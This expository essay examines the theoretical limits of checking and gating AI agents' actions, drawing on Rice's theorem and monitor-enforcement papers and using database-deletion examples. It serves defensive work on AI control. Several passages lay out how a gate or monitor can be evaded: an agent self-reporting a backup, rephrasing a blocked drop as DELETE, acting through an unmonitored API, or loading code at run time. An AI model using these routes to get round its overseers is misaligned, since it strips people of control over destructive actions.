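The simulation keeps anything $p$ does away from the real database. The table exists, nothing depends on it and the login owns it, so the second line works if the script reaches it. The script therefore deletes `orders` exactly when $p$ stops on $x$. Suppose a checker could decide, for every script, whether it ever deletes `orders`. A programmer could then find out whether $p$ stops on $x$ by giving the checker the script's text, without running the script. If the checker returned "deletes", $p$ stops, and if it returned "never deletes", $p$ runs forever. This would solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so the checker can't exist. Pérez-Acle describes the script as "solve this puzzle, then open the safe" and credits the construction to Alfonseca and colleagues, who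 used it to argue that nobody can contain a superintelligence.

The same proof works for any non-trivial rule about programs' visible behavior, not just the rule about `orders`. Let $z$ be a program that runs forever and never does anything visible. The rule either permits or forbids $z$, and because it is non-trivial, some program $q$ gets the opposite verdict. If $q$ replaces the second line of the script, the script behaves like $z$ when $p$ runs forever and like $q$ when $p$ stops. A checker for the rule would again solve the halting problem.

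### A script that waits for a counterexample

The puzzle inside a script can be one that nobody has solved:

```
n = 4
while n is the sum of two primes:
    n = n + 2
DROP TABLE orders
```

Goldbach's conjecture, from the eighteenth century, is that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes, as 8 is 3 + 5. If the conjecture is true, the loop never ends and the script is harmless. Otherwise, the script eventually reaches a counterexample and deletes the table. Mathematicians have found no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, and nobody has proved the conjecture. The script is short and contains no trickery, but a human reviewer who understood every word of it couldn't say whether it will ever delete the table.

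Pérez-Acle ran a version of this program under step limits from ten to a million, and the test permitted it every time. The longest run covered every even number up to 2,000,004. The test caught a control program, which searched for a square of one million or more, at step 1,001, so it does detect violations that occur within the step limit.

Undecidability applies to infinite families of programs for which no single procedure gets every member right, not to a single program such as the Goldbach script. The conjecture is either true or false, so one of two trivial checkers is right about this script, either the one that labels every program harmless or the one that labels every program dangerous. Nobody knows which. Limiting the script's running time removes the uncertainty. Under a limit of one hour it is certainly harmless, because a machine testing a billion even numbers a second would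 need more than sixty years to get past the range that mathematicians have already checked.

### Four premises

A short argument carries the theorem over to agents: whether a command is safe depends on what it does, so safety is a semantic property, so no machine can check it. The theorem supports that conclusion only if four premises hold, and the short version mentions one of them. Here they are against three commands that an agent might issue:

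| Premise | `DROP TABLE orders` | A migration script | `python3 job.py` |
|---|---|---|---|
| The input may be any program | False | False for plain SQL; true if the script may use a general-purpose language | True |
| The rule depends only on behavior | True of "never deletes `orders`" | Same | Same |
| Nothing limits the running time | False | False for plain SQL | True unless something stops the process |
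| The checker must always answer and never be wrong | The owner decides | The owner decides | The owner decides |

For the single statement, the argument fails in the first row because the input is one documented operation that finishes. However, an administrator can attach an event trigger, which makes PostgreSQL run a stored function whenever somebody drops a table. That function may contain loops, but the checker can look up whether any event triggers exist.

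A migration script is a list of statements that alter a database's structure. Suppose one has forty plain SQL statements, no recursive queries, no stored functions and ten conditions of the form "if this column exists". It has at most $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ paths, and a checker given the database's current state has to follow only one. But many migration tools also accept scripts in a general-purpose language, and scripts that use the full power of such a language satisfy the first premise of Rice's theorem.

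Whether a migration is harmless in every possible database state can be undecidable, even if the migration always finishes. A construction by Pérez-Acle is easy to adapt to this case. Suppose a migration script counts the rows in `customers`, simulates a program $p$ for that many steps, and drops `orders` if $p$ has stopped by then. The script always finishes, but it is harmless for every number of customers only if $p$ never stops, so no checker can decide this for all such scripts. If there are 50,000 customers tonight, a checker can find out whether the script is harmless tonight by simulating $p$ for 50,000 steps. Checkers usually need an answer only for the database's current state, although that answer may be out of date by morning.

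The call to the Python interpreter comes closest to meeting the conditions of the theorem, because `job.py` can contain any computation and the text of the command doesn't show which. The methods in the other rows still apply. The operating system can kill the process after ten minutes. The owner can replace the rule about behavior with one about text, such as "no calls to `python3`", which is decidable but very crude. The owner can also let the checker refuse any file it can't analyze. Most files that agents write are short and do ordinary things, and the theorem doesn't imply that any particular one of them is hard to check.

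### Catching violations and clearing programs

Rice's theorem leaves open whether a checker could reliably confirm only violations or only compliance. A property is confirmable if some procedure eventually accepts every true case and never accepts a false one, though it may run forever on a false one. For a prohibition such as "never delete `orders`", Pérez-Acle proves that violations are confirmable but compliance isn't (Theorem 1).

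Running a program on a copy of the database can prove that it deletes a table. If the deletion happens at step 9,412, anyone can confirm it by repeating the run to that step. Some harmless programs have no comparable proof that they never delete the table. If they all did, a checker could search for both kinds of proof at once and would always find one, so it could decide whether any program deletes the table, which Rice's theorem rules out. An hour-long test run without a deletion can raise confidence in a program, but the program may still delete the table in the next minute.

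For other rules, an observer has no sure way to confirm either compliance or violation. A confidentiality rule might require a program to publish the same report whichever of two secret memos it receives. Suppose the program publishes "0" immediately when given memo A, but when given memo B it works on a puzzle first and then publishes "0". If it never finishes the puzzle, the second report never appears and the program breaks the rule, but an observer can never be certain that the report isn't about to come. The same is true of a rule that every customer must eventually get an answer. A customer who has waited a year might get an answer tomorrow, and a program that has answered a million customers might never answer the next one.

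Pérez-Acle's Theorem 2 states that evidence can confirm a property of visible behavior exactly when a finite record of events is enough to establish it and a program can list the records that do. "Makes a tested backup before its first change" qualifies, because later events can't change the fact that the program did so. Pérez-Acle recommends writing requirements in this form where a checkable guarantee is needed. This is sound advice, but the confirmable rule differs from the original one. The shop wants its orders to survive, and a program could follow the confirmable rule and still lose them by making a tested backup, deleting the table and then deleting the backup.

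Some of the harmless programs that a checker fails to clear are fairly short and easy to describe. Suppose a checker clears a program only when it finds a proof that the program never deletes `orders`, and its proofs are never wrong. Somebody can write a program that searches for a proof of its own harmlessness that the checker would accept, and deletes the table if it finds one. If such a proof existed, the program would delete the table and the proof would be wrong. So no such proof exists, the search never ends, and the program is harmless but never cleared. The program is about as long as the checker plus a constant. Pérez-Acle built these programs for four simple checkers of 64 to 409 characters, and the surrounding code added a little under a thousand characters each time.

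### What a time limit changes

Whether a program deletes `orders` within $T$ steps is decidable, because a checker can run the program on a copy of the data for $T$ steps and see whether `orders` is deleted. Pérez-Acle's Theorem 3 shows that no checker can get the same answer faster for every program by reading the code.

Call the program $d_T$. It runs the checker on its own text with the limit $T$, then does the opposite of what the answer predicts: it deletes the table if the answer is "harmless" and does nothing if the answer is "dangerous". If the checker answers well before the limit, $d_T$ has time left to prove it wrong. A checker that is always right must therefore spend nearly the whole limit on $d_T$. Under the assumption that one program can simulate another at a constant cost per step, the checker's running time $t$ satisfies

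$$t \ge \frac{T}{c}$$

for large $T$, where $c$ is a constant that depends on the checker. The text of $d_T$ barely grows with $T$, so a short program can force a very long check.

To demonstrate this, Pérez-Acle tested eight checkers on programs of this kind, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that simulated the program for the full limit was right at every limit. The other seven were wrong every time, including one that simulated for half the limit, one that searched the code for the forbidden operation and one that always refused.

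Real computers are finite, so everything about them is decidable despite Rice's theorem, but this is of little use because deciding can take too many steps. A program with $m$ bits of memory can pass through $2^m$ configurations before it must repeat one, and Pérez-Acle shows that an always-correct checker needs on the order of $2^m$ steps for some such programs. With only 300 bits of memory, $2^m$ is about $2 \times 10^{90}$, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

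A deliberately chosen limit is far more useful than the one the hardware happens to impose. If the shop kills every agent script after ten minutes, an exact check takes ten minutes and a copy of the database, which many companies would gladly accept before touching production. An exact check can't be much faster in the worst case, since any check that is faster on every script must sometimes refuse to answer or get it wrong. The worst case also requires an opponent who has the checker's code and writes a program to defeat it. An agent that is only tidying up a database has no reason to submit $d_T$, though it might accidentally write something equally hard to check.

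### How rare the hard cases were

To estimate how often ordinary programs cause trouble, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs for a simple machine with three registers (memory cells that hold numbers). There were 200,000 programs at each even length from 4 to 24 instructions. One of the possible instructions was designated as forbidden, and about 1.6% of the programs executed it.

At every program length, at least half of the offending programs broke the rule within 6 steps. Among the longest programs, checking the first 8 steps missed 30.2% of offenders, checking 16 missed 2.9%, and checking 32 missed 0.2%. Of roughly 35,000 offenders in total, a 64-step test missed two, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none. Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial, not typical".

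That is only partly reassuring. Random instructions rarely produce a program that waits for a set time or condition before acting, but people often write them, such as a job that sleeps until three in the morning, a clean-up that runs on the first of the month, or a script that deletes old files only when the disk is 90% full. A short test run can miss what these programs do. The experiment's error counts also exclude every program whose true behavior the analysis couldn't establish, and these probably include the hardest ones. Pérez-Acle notes that a different distribution of programs would give different rates, and that his figures don't estimate how deployed agents behave.

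One kind of error didn't shrink with longer tests, at least up to the 4,096 steps he tried. For the confidentiality rule, the test still wrongly refused up to 0.37% of the harmless programs. At the two longest limits where he examined these cases, every wrongly refused program publishes the same endless report in both runs, but at different speeds. Whenever the test stops, one report is longer than the other, so the two look different.

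### What a monitor has to predict

*The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) applies the theorem more ambitiously. Alan McCann works at Mashin, which builds a system for running AI workflows, and the remedy he proposes is that system's architecture. He argues that any attempt to control an AI system's effects by judging its behavior runs into Rice's theorem. He concludes that no static analysis (inspection of the code without running it) can determine in general whether a program will break a policy. He also concludes that no runtime monitor can determine in general whether an arbitrary program's next action will break a policy, unless it restricts which programs it monitors, and that no content filter can determine in general whether an arbitrary output violates a semantic constraint.

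McCann's claim about static analysis follows from Rice's theorem, provided "determine in general" means giving an exact answer for every program. He grants that approximations remain possible and that the theorem may not apply to restricted languages.

The claim about monitors is true on one reading. While the two-line script from the proof is still running its simulation, its next visible action will be a deletion if $p$ stops, and otherwise there will be no next action. Nobody can predict in general which it will be. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann (2021), in *Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour*, prove something similar for robots. Their observer can read a robot's program and watch it for any finite period, and must say whether the robot will always follow a given set of rules. Rice's theorem doesn't apply directly because, unlike the programs it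 covers, these robots keep interacting and always produce their next action in finite time. They therefore prove an analogue for robots with unlimited memory, showing that no algorithm lets the observer answer correctly for every robot. A later report in the same series, *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties* (2022), also proves an analogue of the theorem for robots, along with an impossibility result for checking them interactively.

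A gate avoids that prediction by waiting until the program proposes `DROP TABLE orders` and then checking the proposal. If the program never proposes it, there is nothing to block. In *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, Jilk (2016) describes an agent as a policy that picks the next action from the history so far, and uses Rice's theorem to show that no general procedure can verify that a policy always picks acceptable actions. He also describes a "deontological governor", which takes the history and the next proposed action and passes the action on only if it conforms to the rules. He writes that this governor should be relatively straightforward to build if the rules are decidable. It also doesn't need rebuilding when the agent's code changes. McCann points out that even agents with a limited number of steps have far too many possible histories to enumerate, but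 a gate has to examine only the actual history.

McCann reaches much the same position later in his paper. He proposes that programs declare each intended effect as structured data, which a single boundary then permits or denies. He argues that Rice's theorem doesn't apply because the boundary examines the declaration rather than the program. In ordinary usage, that boundary is a runtime monitor that can block effects. McCann reserves "monitor" for a system that only observes, and calls one that can block effects a governance boundary. That definition makes the paper nearly consistent, but then its objection to monitors is only that they can't block and may not see everything, which has nothing to do with Rice's theorem.

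McCann's companion paper, *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (2026), uses a proof assistant (software that checks every step of a proof) to verify that programs in his system can express any computation while every effect still passes through the checks. If a check fails, the program hangs and the effect doesn't happen. The theorem assumes that programs have no other way to cause effects. Under that assumption, it is good evidence against the broad claim about monitors, because the checks work without limiting what programs can compute.

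The claim about content filters confuses undecidability with the lack of a formal specification. Rice's theorem applies to programs, not to finite pieces of text such as emails, so it has no bearing on whether a given email contains a customer's address. McCann concedes that filters avoid the theorem by checking outputs one at a time, but objects that nobody can formally specify "harmful". That may well be right, but it doesn't follow from Rice's theorem.

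He also calculates how the chance of missing an action grows with the number of actions. If a monitor misses 1% of the ways in which a system can act, the chance that at least one of $n$ actions escapes it is $1 - 0.99^n$, or 63% after 100 actions. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that an agent chooses each action independently and with equal probability from all the ways it can act. An agent that uses only one well-monitored tool may never reach the gap, while one that has found the unmonitored route may use it every time. The remedy in either case is to close the gap, which no theorem rules out.

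Undecidability returns at the gate when the proposed action is a program. If an agent proposes `python3 job.py`, the gate can read the declaration and still be unable to determine what the file will do. Jilk raises the same difficulty for an agent that creates a successor. The rules would have to permit only successors that obey them, and he has shown that deciding whether a successor obeys them is uncomputable. He suggests requiring the successor to run under the same governor. For a script, this means putting the gate between the running script and the database, where it judges each statement as it arrives, so nobody needs to predict the statements from the file.

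### Refusing what can't be decided

A checker that has to judge the whole file in advance can still avoid false negatives if it is allowed false positives. Such a checker is called sound: it never clears a program that breaks the rule, though it may refuse programs that obey it. The standard technique is abstract interpretation. Instead of running the program on actual values, the analysis works through the code with rough descriptions that cover every value a variable might have. Here is a small example:

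```
if today is a weekday:
    t = "orders_tmp"
else:
    t = "order_lines_tmp"
drop the table named t
```

Suppose the analysis describes a piece of text by its opening letters. After the two branches, `t` is either `orders_tmp` or `order_lines_tmp`, so the analysis records only that `t` begins with `order`, the longest opening they share. The name `orders` also begins that way, so the analysis can't rule out that the script deletes the shop's orders. The checker therefore rejects a harmless script, which is a false positive. A more detailed description, such as a list of up to ten exact names, would let the checker accept the script, but that list couldn't hold all the names for a script that might drop any of eleven tables.

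Rough descriptions allow the analysis to finish even when the program doesn't. If a loop keeps adding `_x` to the name `tmp`, there are infinitely many possible names, but the description "begins with `tmp`" covers them all. A second pass through the loop doesn't change that description, so the analysis stops. With the Goldbach script, the analysis doesn't check whether the loop ends. It assumes that the loop may end, finds a deletion after it and rejects the script. It rejects every script that simulates a puzzle and then drops `orders`, including those whose puzzles provably never end.

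Better descriptions reduce false positives but can't eliminate them. A description gives exact answers only if it never groups a harmless program with a dangerous one. Pérez-Acle proves that a program able to compute such a description and look up each group's verdict would decide the original question, which Rice's theorem rules out. He also proves that a sound checker always fails to clear infinitely many harmless programs.

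How many harmless programs a sound checker rejects depends on the checker and on the programs. Pérez-Acle measured a very crude sound rule, "contains no forbidden operation anywhere", on every possible machine of a simple kind with three to five internal states. It cleared 71.9% of the harmless machines with three states but only 47.3% of those with five, so it rejected more than half of the harmless five-state machines. An exact checker exists for machines this small, so these rejections come from the crudeness of the rule and not from undecidability. More careful sound methods did much better on the 483,641 shortest programs for his register machine, classifying 98.2% of them without error.

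Linux has used a sound checker in production for years. Its kernel, the core of the operating system, can load small extensions called eBPF programs, and a verifier admits only those it can prove safe. A programmer whose harmless extension is refused has to rewrite it in a form the verifier can prove safe, which can be tedious. An agent could do this rewriting in seconds. Told that the checker can't determine the value of the variable `t`, it could look up the day of the week and propose `DROP TABLE orders_tmp` instead. False positives may therefore be less of a burden for agents than for human programmers, at least for scripts that have a simpler equivalent. The job that has to read its table names from a file at run time has no such equivalent, so somebody has to approve it or run it behind a gate.

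### What the theorem takes for granted

The checker in the proof has the program's complete text, the database's starting state and a rule with a definite meaning. Pérez-Acle states that the obstacle he studies is computational, not informational. A real checker often fails before it reaches that obstacle, because it lacks information. If `job.py` downloads its second half when it runs, a checker that reads the file beforehand doesn't have the whole program. The missing half may be a single `DROP TABLE`, which any checker would have recognized.

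The theorem also requires that any two programs that behave the same way either both have the property or both lack it. Acceptability doesn't meet this requirement, since the privacy officer and the spiteful support worker would delete Vera Holt's row with the same command, but only the officer's deletion would be acceptable. To apply the theorem, one must first replace "acceptable" with a property defined only by behavior and recorded facts, such as "never deletes a customer who has no erasure request on file". The theorem then applies to that property even if it was poorly chosen, so a version that omitted court orders would be as undecidable as one that included them.

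## What a gate can enforce one command at a time

Rice's theorem is no obstacle to a gate, because the gate waits for each command instead of predicting it. But the gate has only a record of what has happened so far and the command about to run. It has no information about what will happen next, so it can't enforce some rules, however much computing power it has.

### Why a monitor enforces only safety properties

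In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) studied monitors that follow a program's steps and terminate the program when it is about to break a rule. Firewalls and the access checks in operating systems work this way. He proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties.

Call a sequence of events a history, whether it ends or goes on forever, and let $P$ be the set of histories that a rule allows. The rule is a safety property if every history $\sigma$ that breaks it has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair:

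$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i \;\, \forall \tau : \; \sigma_{\le i}\,\tau \notin P$$

Here $\sigma_{\le i}$ is the first $i$ events and $\tau$ is any continuation. "Never drop `orders`" is a safety property because the breach happens at one particular event and nothing afterwards undoes it. A rule can be a safety property without keeping anyone safe. "Never make a backup" is one, and a gate could enforce it perfectly.

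The proof starts from the fact that a monitor observes only the run that is happening, so its rule must be checkable on each history by itself. That excludes a rule such as "the weekly report must reveal nothing about Vera Holt's address", because whether the report reveals anything depends on what it would have contained if her address had been different, and that run never took place.

A monitor also can't allow a violation that a later event might correct, because the program may stop before that event. So once a history has broken the rule, every continuation must count as broken too. And the monitor has to act after finitely many events, so every forbidden history must already be forbidden at some finite point. Together these two conditions give the definition above. They exclude the rule "every table taken offline must eventually come back", because no finite wait breaks it. Schneider's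 example is a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can block every action except delivering the service, but it can't make the seller deliver.

If a rule isn't a safety property, a monitor can sometimes enforce a stricter rule that is. The strictest rule permits nothing, so it is easy to enforce but useless. One of Schneider's examples is less strict and bars a program from sending any message after it has read a file. This prevents the program from leaking the file in a message, but it also blocks messages unrelated to the file.

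### An automaton for the backup rule

Schneider writes safety properties as automata. An automaton has a set of states and a table of the events that move it from one state to another. The monitor runs the automaton alongside the program and stops any event for which the table lists no move from the current state.

Suppose the shop forbids dropping a table unless a backup was verified in the last hour. The automaton's state is $m$, the number of minutes since the last verification, up to 60. A state of 61 means that more than 60 minutes have passed or that no backup has been verified. The automaton starts at 61.

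| Event | If $m \le 60$ | If $m = 61$ |
|---|---|---|
| A backup is verified | $m$ becomes 0 | $m$ becomes 0 |
| A minute passes | $m$ goes up by 1 | $m$ stays at 61 |
| Someone proposes a drop | Allow | No move, so block |
| Someone proposes any other command | Allow | Allow |

Here are two runs with the same commands at different times:

| Run | Time | Event | $m$ | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
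| Permitted | 14:00 | Backup verified | 0 | |
| | 14:10 | `SELECT count(*) FROM import_tmp` | 10 | Allow |
| | 14:40 | `DROP TABLE import_tmp` | 40 | Allow |
| Blocked | 14:00 | Backup verified | 0 | |
| | 14:10 | `SELECT count(*) FROM import_tmp` | 10 | Allow |
| | 15:10 | `DROP TABLE import_tmp` | 61 | Block |

Unlike a label on the command, this automaton can return different answers for the same text, and it needs only 62 states. Schneider's monitor would terminate the program at 15:10, whereas a gate for an agent would usually refuse only that command and leave the agent running, so the agent could verify a backup and try again. The shop can add further rules as separate automata, and a command then runs only if every automaton allows it.

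### Events that a gate can only observe

Schneider noticed that a monitor can't enforce every safety property, because it can't stop time from passing. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) adds this limit to the theory by distinguishing controllable events, which a monitor can prevent, such as a login, from events it can only observe, such as the passing of a minute.

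Basin and colleagues compare two rules. The first forbids logins for three time units after a failure. A monitor can enforce it because only a login can break it, and the monitor can block logins. The second requires the system to answer each request within three time units. A monitor can't enforce this one because the rule is broken when time passes without an answer, which the monitor can't prevent. They prove that a monitor can enforce a rule exactly when three conditions hold: every breach happens at an event the monitor controls, a program can determine whether a finite history could still end in compliance, and a system complies before it has done anything.

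A gate can enforce the backup rule, because breaking it requires a drop, which the gate can block. Suppose the owner instead wants somebody to verify a backup within an hour *after* each drop. That rule is broken when the hour passes without a verification, and the gate then has no command to block. It could refuse every drop from the start, but that would also block the drops that somebody was going to follow up in time. Verifying the backup before the drop is better anyway, since a check that fails afterward comes too late to save the table.

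A gate may be unable to control other people's actions, just as it can't control the passage of time. Basin and colleagues mention administrators granting permissions, which most subsystems can observe but not prevent. A gate on the shop's database can't stop a colleague from deleting the last good backup on another server. It therefore can't enforce "there is always a recent backup", but it can enforce "no drop without a recent backup" if it learns of the deletion.

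An owner can test a rule for this problem in advance. Basin and colleagues show that a program can always determine whether a monitor could enforce a rule written as a finite automaton, like the backup rule, although the test can be slow. If the automaton also has a stack, which lets it remember an unlimited list of steps to undo, no program can determine this in general.

### Holding commands back

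The monitors so far can only let an event happen or stop it. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, proved that monitors which can only accept actions or halt the program can enforce exactly the safety properties that a program can check and that an empty history satisfies. They then considered edit automata, which can also suppress actions and insert new ones. Their monitors must be sound, meaning that the output always obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that if the input already obeys the rule, the output is equivalent to it.

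Suppose the shop requires every batch of changes to `customers` to end with an entry in an audit log. After the first change, the history breaks the rule because it has no entry yet, but the next command may add one. A monitor that can only stop commands must either block every batch or risk letting through one that never gets its entry. An edit automaton holds the changes back, answers the agent as though they had run, and releases them all to the table only when the entry arrives.

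Ligatti and colleagues show that this method works for what they call renewal properties, again provided that a program can check them and the empty history complies. Such a rule allows an endless history exactly when it allows infinitely many of its finite beginnings. In the audit example, the allowed beginnings are those that stop just as a batch ends. Their counterexample is the rule that a program must eventually close every resource it opens. If the program always opens a new resource before closing the last, some resource is always open, so the monitor would hold the commands back forever.

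The method fails when a command has to reach the outside world before anyone can tell whether it was acceptable. A monitor can't wait for the reply to an email before deciding whether to send it. The method can also be dangerous. If a monitor holds back the revocation of a leaked key but reports that it has run, the intruder keeps reading files. The method suits database changes much better, because a PostgreSQL transaction shows a session its own changes but hides them from other sessions until it commits. Railway's 48-hour wait is a cruder version of the same idea.

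Inserting commands also has limits. A monitor could enforce the rule about verifying a backup after each drop by running the check itself in the fifty-fifth minute, but only if it had a login for the backup server and the server was working.

### Checking, monitoring and rewriting

In *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider (2006) compared monitoring a program to checking or rewriting it before it runs.

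| Method | Rules it can enforce | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Check the program first | Exactly the decidable ones | The program stops within 100 steps |
| Monitor the run | Only rules whose violations are confirmable, and not all of those | The program never writes to the part of the disk that starts the machine |
| Rewrite the program first | All those a real monitor can enforce, and some others | The program behaves as though a secret file didn't exist |

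A monitor can enforce nearly every rule that a prior check can, because it can run that check as soon as the program loads. But a prior check is sometimes better because it rejects a program before any work has started, whereas a monitor may interrupt it halfway. If a gate blocks statement 23 of a 40-statement migration, the first 22 have already run. Unless the whole migration is one transaction that PostgreSQL can roll back, somebody has to repair a half-altered database.

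Rewriting can enforce the secret file rule, which requires a program to behave exactly as it would if the file weren't there. To check this, a monitor would have to compare the run with one that never happens. A rewriter instead changes the program so that every directory listing leaves out the file, and it doesn't need to determine whether the original would have reacted to it. The shop could protect salaries the same way, by redirecting every query on the `staff` table to a view without the salary column.

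Hamlen and colleagues also found that some rules meet Schneider's conditions but cannot be enforced by any real monitor. The rules a monitor can enforce are those that meet his conditions and that a rewriter could also enforce.

A monitor can fail for two reasons that people often confuse. It may not observe the events the rule covers, in which case no other monitor in the same position could do better. Or it may observe them but lack the computing power to judge them. A gate on PocketOS's database connection would have failed for the first reason, because the agent deleted the volume through Railway's API and no `DROP` passed through the connection.

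### Enforceable, given the predicates

In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) applies this theory to agents whose actions can't be undone. A gate between the agent and its tools allows, blocks or replaces each proposed action. To decide, it can use a fixed list of predicates, which are yes-or-no questions about the action and what has happened so far, such as "Does this email contain personal data?" Ray's first theorem assumes that the answers are correct.

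Given those answers, a gate can enforce a rule exactly when the rule is a safety property and the gate can recognize its good histories. A good history is a finite one from which full compliance is still possible. A gate enforces a rule if it lets no breach through and never alters or blocks anything in a history that complies. The theorem covers every rule except the one that forbids every history.

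One half of the proof shows how a gate can enforce any safety property. For each proposed action, the gate checks whether the history with that action added would still comply with the rule, and blocks the action if not. The other half shows that a gate can't enforce a rule that isn't a safety property. Some endless history breaks such a rule even though each of its finite beginnings could also be the start of a history that complies. If an agent proposes the actions of this endless history one by one, the gate has to allow each of them, because the history so far might still turn out to comply. The whole forbidden history therefore gets through.

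Ray's example is the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. The gate can't know in advance whether a confirmation will follow, so it may block a payment that would have been confirmed or allow one that never is. An edit automaton could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived, but Ray's gate has to decide immediately. Letting the gate substitute a different action doesn't allow it to enforce any more rules.

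In this theorem a blocked command has no effect, so blocking can never turn a good history bad. The theorem leaves out what the agent does next. An agent that is refused `DROP TABLE import_tmp` may try `DELETE FROM import_tmp`. The gate checks that command too, but allows it if the rule covers only drops, and the guarantee still holds for the rule as written.

Most of the difficulty has moved into the predicates. Ray describes an assistant that sends emails and makes payments under three rules:

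- never transfer more than a set amount to any one recipient in a day;
- send nothing after the user has revoked access;
- never email personal data to anyone who isn't on an approved list.

To enforce the payment limit, a gate needs a running total for each recipient and a reliable clock. To enforce the revocation rule, it has to remember one event. The rule on personal data depends on whether an email contains any, and Ray notes that only a fallible judge can determine that. The theorem makes no distinction between the three rules because it assumes that all of this information is already available and correct.

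An extreme case shows how much the theorem depends on this assumption. If the gate can evaluate the predicate "is this command acceptable, given the state and the request?", it needs no memory, because it can allow every command for which the predicate is true. By the theorem, this gate enforces acceptability perfectly. But the predicate is the relation $\mathrm{Acceptable}(c, s, r)$, and nobody knows how to compute it.

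### When a predicate gives the wrong answer

Realistic rules hide the same problem better. Suppose the shop extends its backup rule so that, in production, nobody may drop a table unless the owner has agreed and a backup was verified in the last hour. Let $\mathit{prod}$ mean that the target is production and $\mathit{agreed}$ that the owner has agreed to this drop. Then

$$\text{allow the drop} \iff \neg\,\mathit{prod} \;\lor\; (\mathit{agreed} \land m \le 60)$$

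Any programmer could build this in an afternoon. The predicates need ways of getting their answers, and each common way can go wrong:

| Predicate | A common way to answer it | How the answer goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Is this production? | Look for "prod" in the server's name | The shop has moved its live database to a server called `db-7` |
| Did the owner agree? | Look for "approved" in the work ticket | The owner approved dropping a different table |
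| Was a backup verified? | Check that the backup program reported no error | The program restored an empty file without complaint |
| Is this a drop? | Look for `DROP TABLE` | The command is `DROP SCHEMA shop CASCADE` |

In a variant of the blocked run, again with $m = 61$ at 15:10, the agent is connected to `db-7` and proposes `DROP TABLE orders`. The owner hasn't agreed to anything. The gate looks for "prod" in the server's name, doesn't find it and sets $\mathit{prod}$ to false. This makes the formula true whatever the other two answers are, so the gate allows the drop and the shop loses its orders. The value of $m$ was right and the automaton made every move correctly, but the wrong value of $\mathit{prod}$ was enough to let the command through.

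The last row of the table describes a problem that Schneider raised about his own example. The automaton that forbids messages after a file read works only if its predicate for "send" covers every way the program can send a message. Some of those ways may be deep inside the system, so someone who knows the system thoroughly has to find them all.

If the gate mistakes production for a test server, the shop can lose its orders, whereas the opposite mistake may block a harmless drop and delay somebody by a few minutes. Wrongly concluding that the owner has agreed is likewise more harmful than wrongly concluding that they haven't. So a gate that can't get an answer should assume that the target is production, that the owner hasn't agreed and that there is no recent backup. This default wouldn't have helped with `db-7`, because the test on the name returned a definite "no". The shop would do better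 to keep a list of servers known *not* to be production and treat every other server as live.

The answers also have to come from a source the agent can't tamper with. Schneider requires that the monitored program can't change the automaton's state and that the automaton's input matches what really happened. If the agent itself reports that a backup has been verified, it can set $m$ to 0 without verifying anything, so the report should come from the backup server.

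Even when the gate gets correct answers, a bad rule can let it allow a harmful command. Suppose that at 14:30 someone verifies the backup from 02:00, and that at 15:00 the owner agrees to drop `orders`, believing the table is an old copy. Then $\mathit{prod}$ and $\mathit{agreed}$ are true, $m$ is 30, and the gate allows the drop. The backup is sound but 13 hours old, so the shop loses 2,600 orders. The rule used the time since someone verified the backup, but it should have used the backup's age.

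### What a gate must let through

A gate that blocks everything never breaks a prohibition, so a useful gate also needs a statement of what it must let through. Pérez-Acle provides one for a gate that judges whole programs from their text. Let $\mathit{Must}$ be the programs that the gate is obliged to admit, and $\mathit{May}$ all the programs that obey the rule. The gate does its job if

$$\mathit{Must} \subseteq \mathit{Admitted} \subseteq \mathit{May}$$

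By his Theorem 4, a gate that always reaches a verdict can achieve this exactly when some decidable set lies between $\mathit{Must}$ and $\mathit{May}$. If the gate may keep some programs waiting forever, a confirmable set is enough. This holds because the programs that a working gate admits form such a set, and testing whether each program belongs to such a set gives a working gate.

The gate therefore doesn't have to sort every program correctly. Pérez-Acle gives the example of programs with two instructions, one that loads a number and one that returns it. All are harmless, and anyone can recognize them from their text. A gate that must admit only these programs can do so without error, even though no procedure can sort all programs correctly.

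The same approach works for database commands. Suppose the shop's agent loads a supplier's price list every night. It creates a table in the `scratch` schema, counts the rows, then drops the table. The gate allows only three forms of command: `CREATE TABLE scratch.` followed by a name and plain columns, `SELECT count(*) FROM scratch.` followed by a name, and `DROP TABLE scratch.` followed by a name and nothing else.

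| Command | Must the gate allow it? | May the gate allow it? | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| `CREATE TABLE scratch.prices (item text, price numeric)` | Yes | Yes | Allow |
| `SELECT count(*) FROM scratch.prices` | Yes | Yes | Allow |
| `DROP TABLE scratch.prices` | Yes | Yes | Allow |
| `DROP TABLE scratch.old_test` | No | Yes | Allow |
| `DROP TABLE shop.promo_2018` | No | Yes, nobody needs it | Block |
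| `DROP TABLE scratch.prices CASCADE` | No | No, a view in `shop` depends on it | Block |
| `DROP TABLE shop.orders` | No | No | Block |
| `python3 job.py` | No | Nobody has worked it out | Block |

The gate doesn't have to answer the question in the last row. It also blocks dropping `promo_2018`, which would have been fine, but nobody promised the agent that it could do that. Like the earlier rule for `scratch`, the three forms are safe only if nobody keeps anything valuable there and dropping a table sets off no harmful event trigger.

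If the owner promises that the gate will admit every harmless script, $\mathit{Must}$ and $\mathit{May}$ become the same set, and the gate has to admit exactly the harmless scripts. No gate can do this, even if it is allowed to keep scripts waiting, because that set is neither decidable nor confirmable. The owner could instead promise to admit every script that arrives with a machine-checkable proof that it is harmless. This is called proof-carrying code, and Pérez-Acle lists it among the mechanisms that fit his theorem. Some harmless scripts have no such proof, and for the others the script's writer has to find one.

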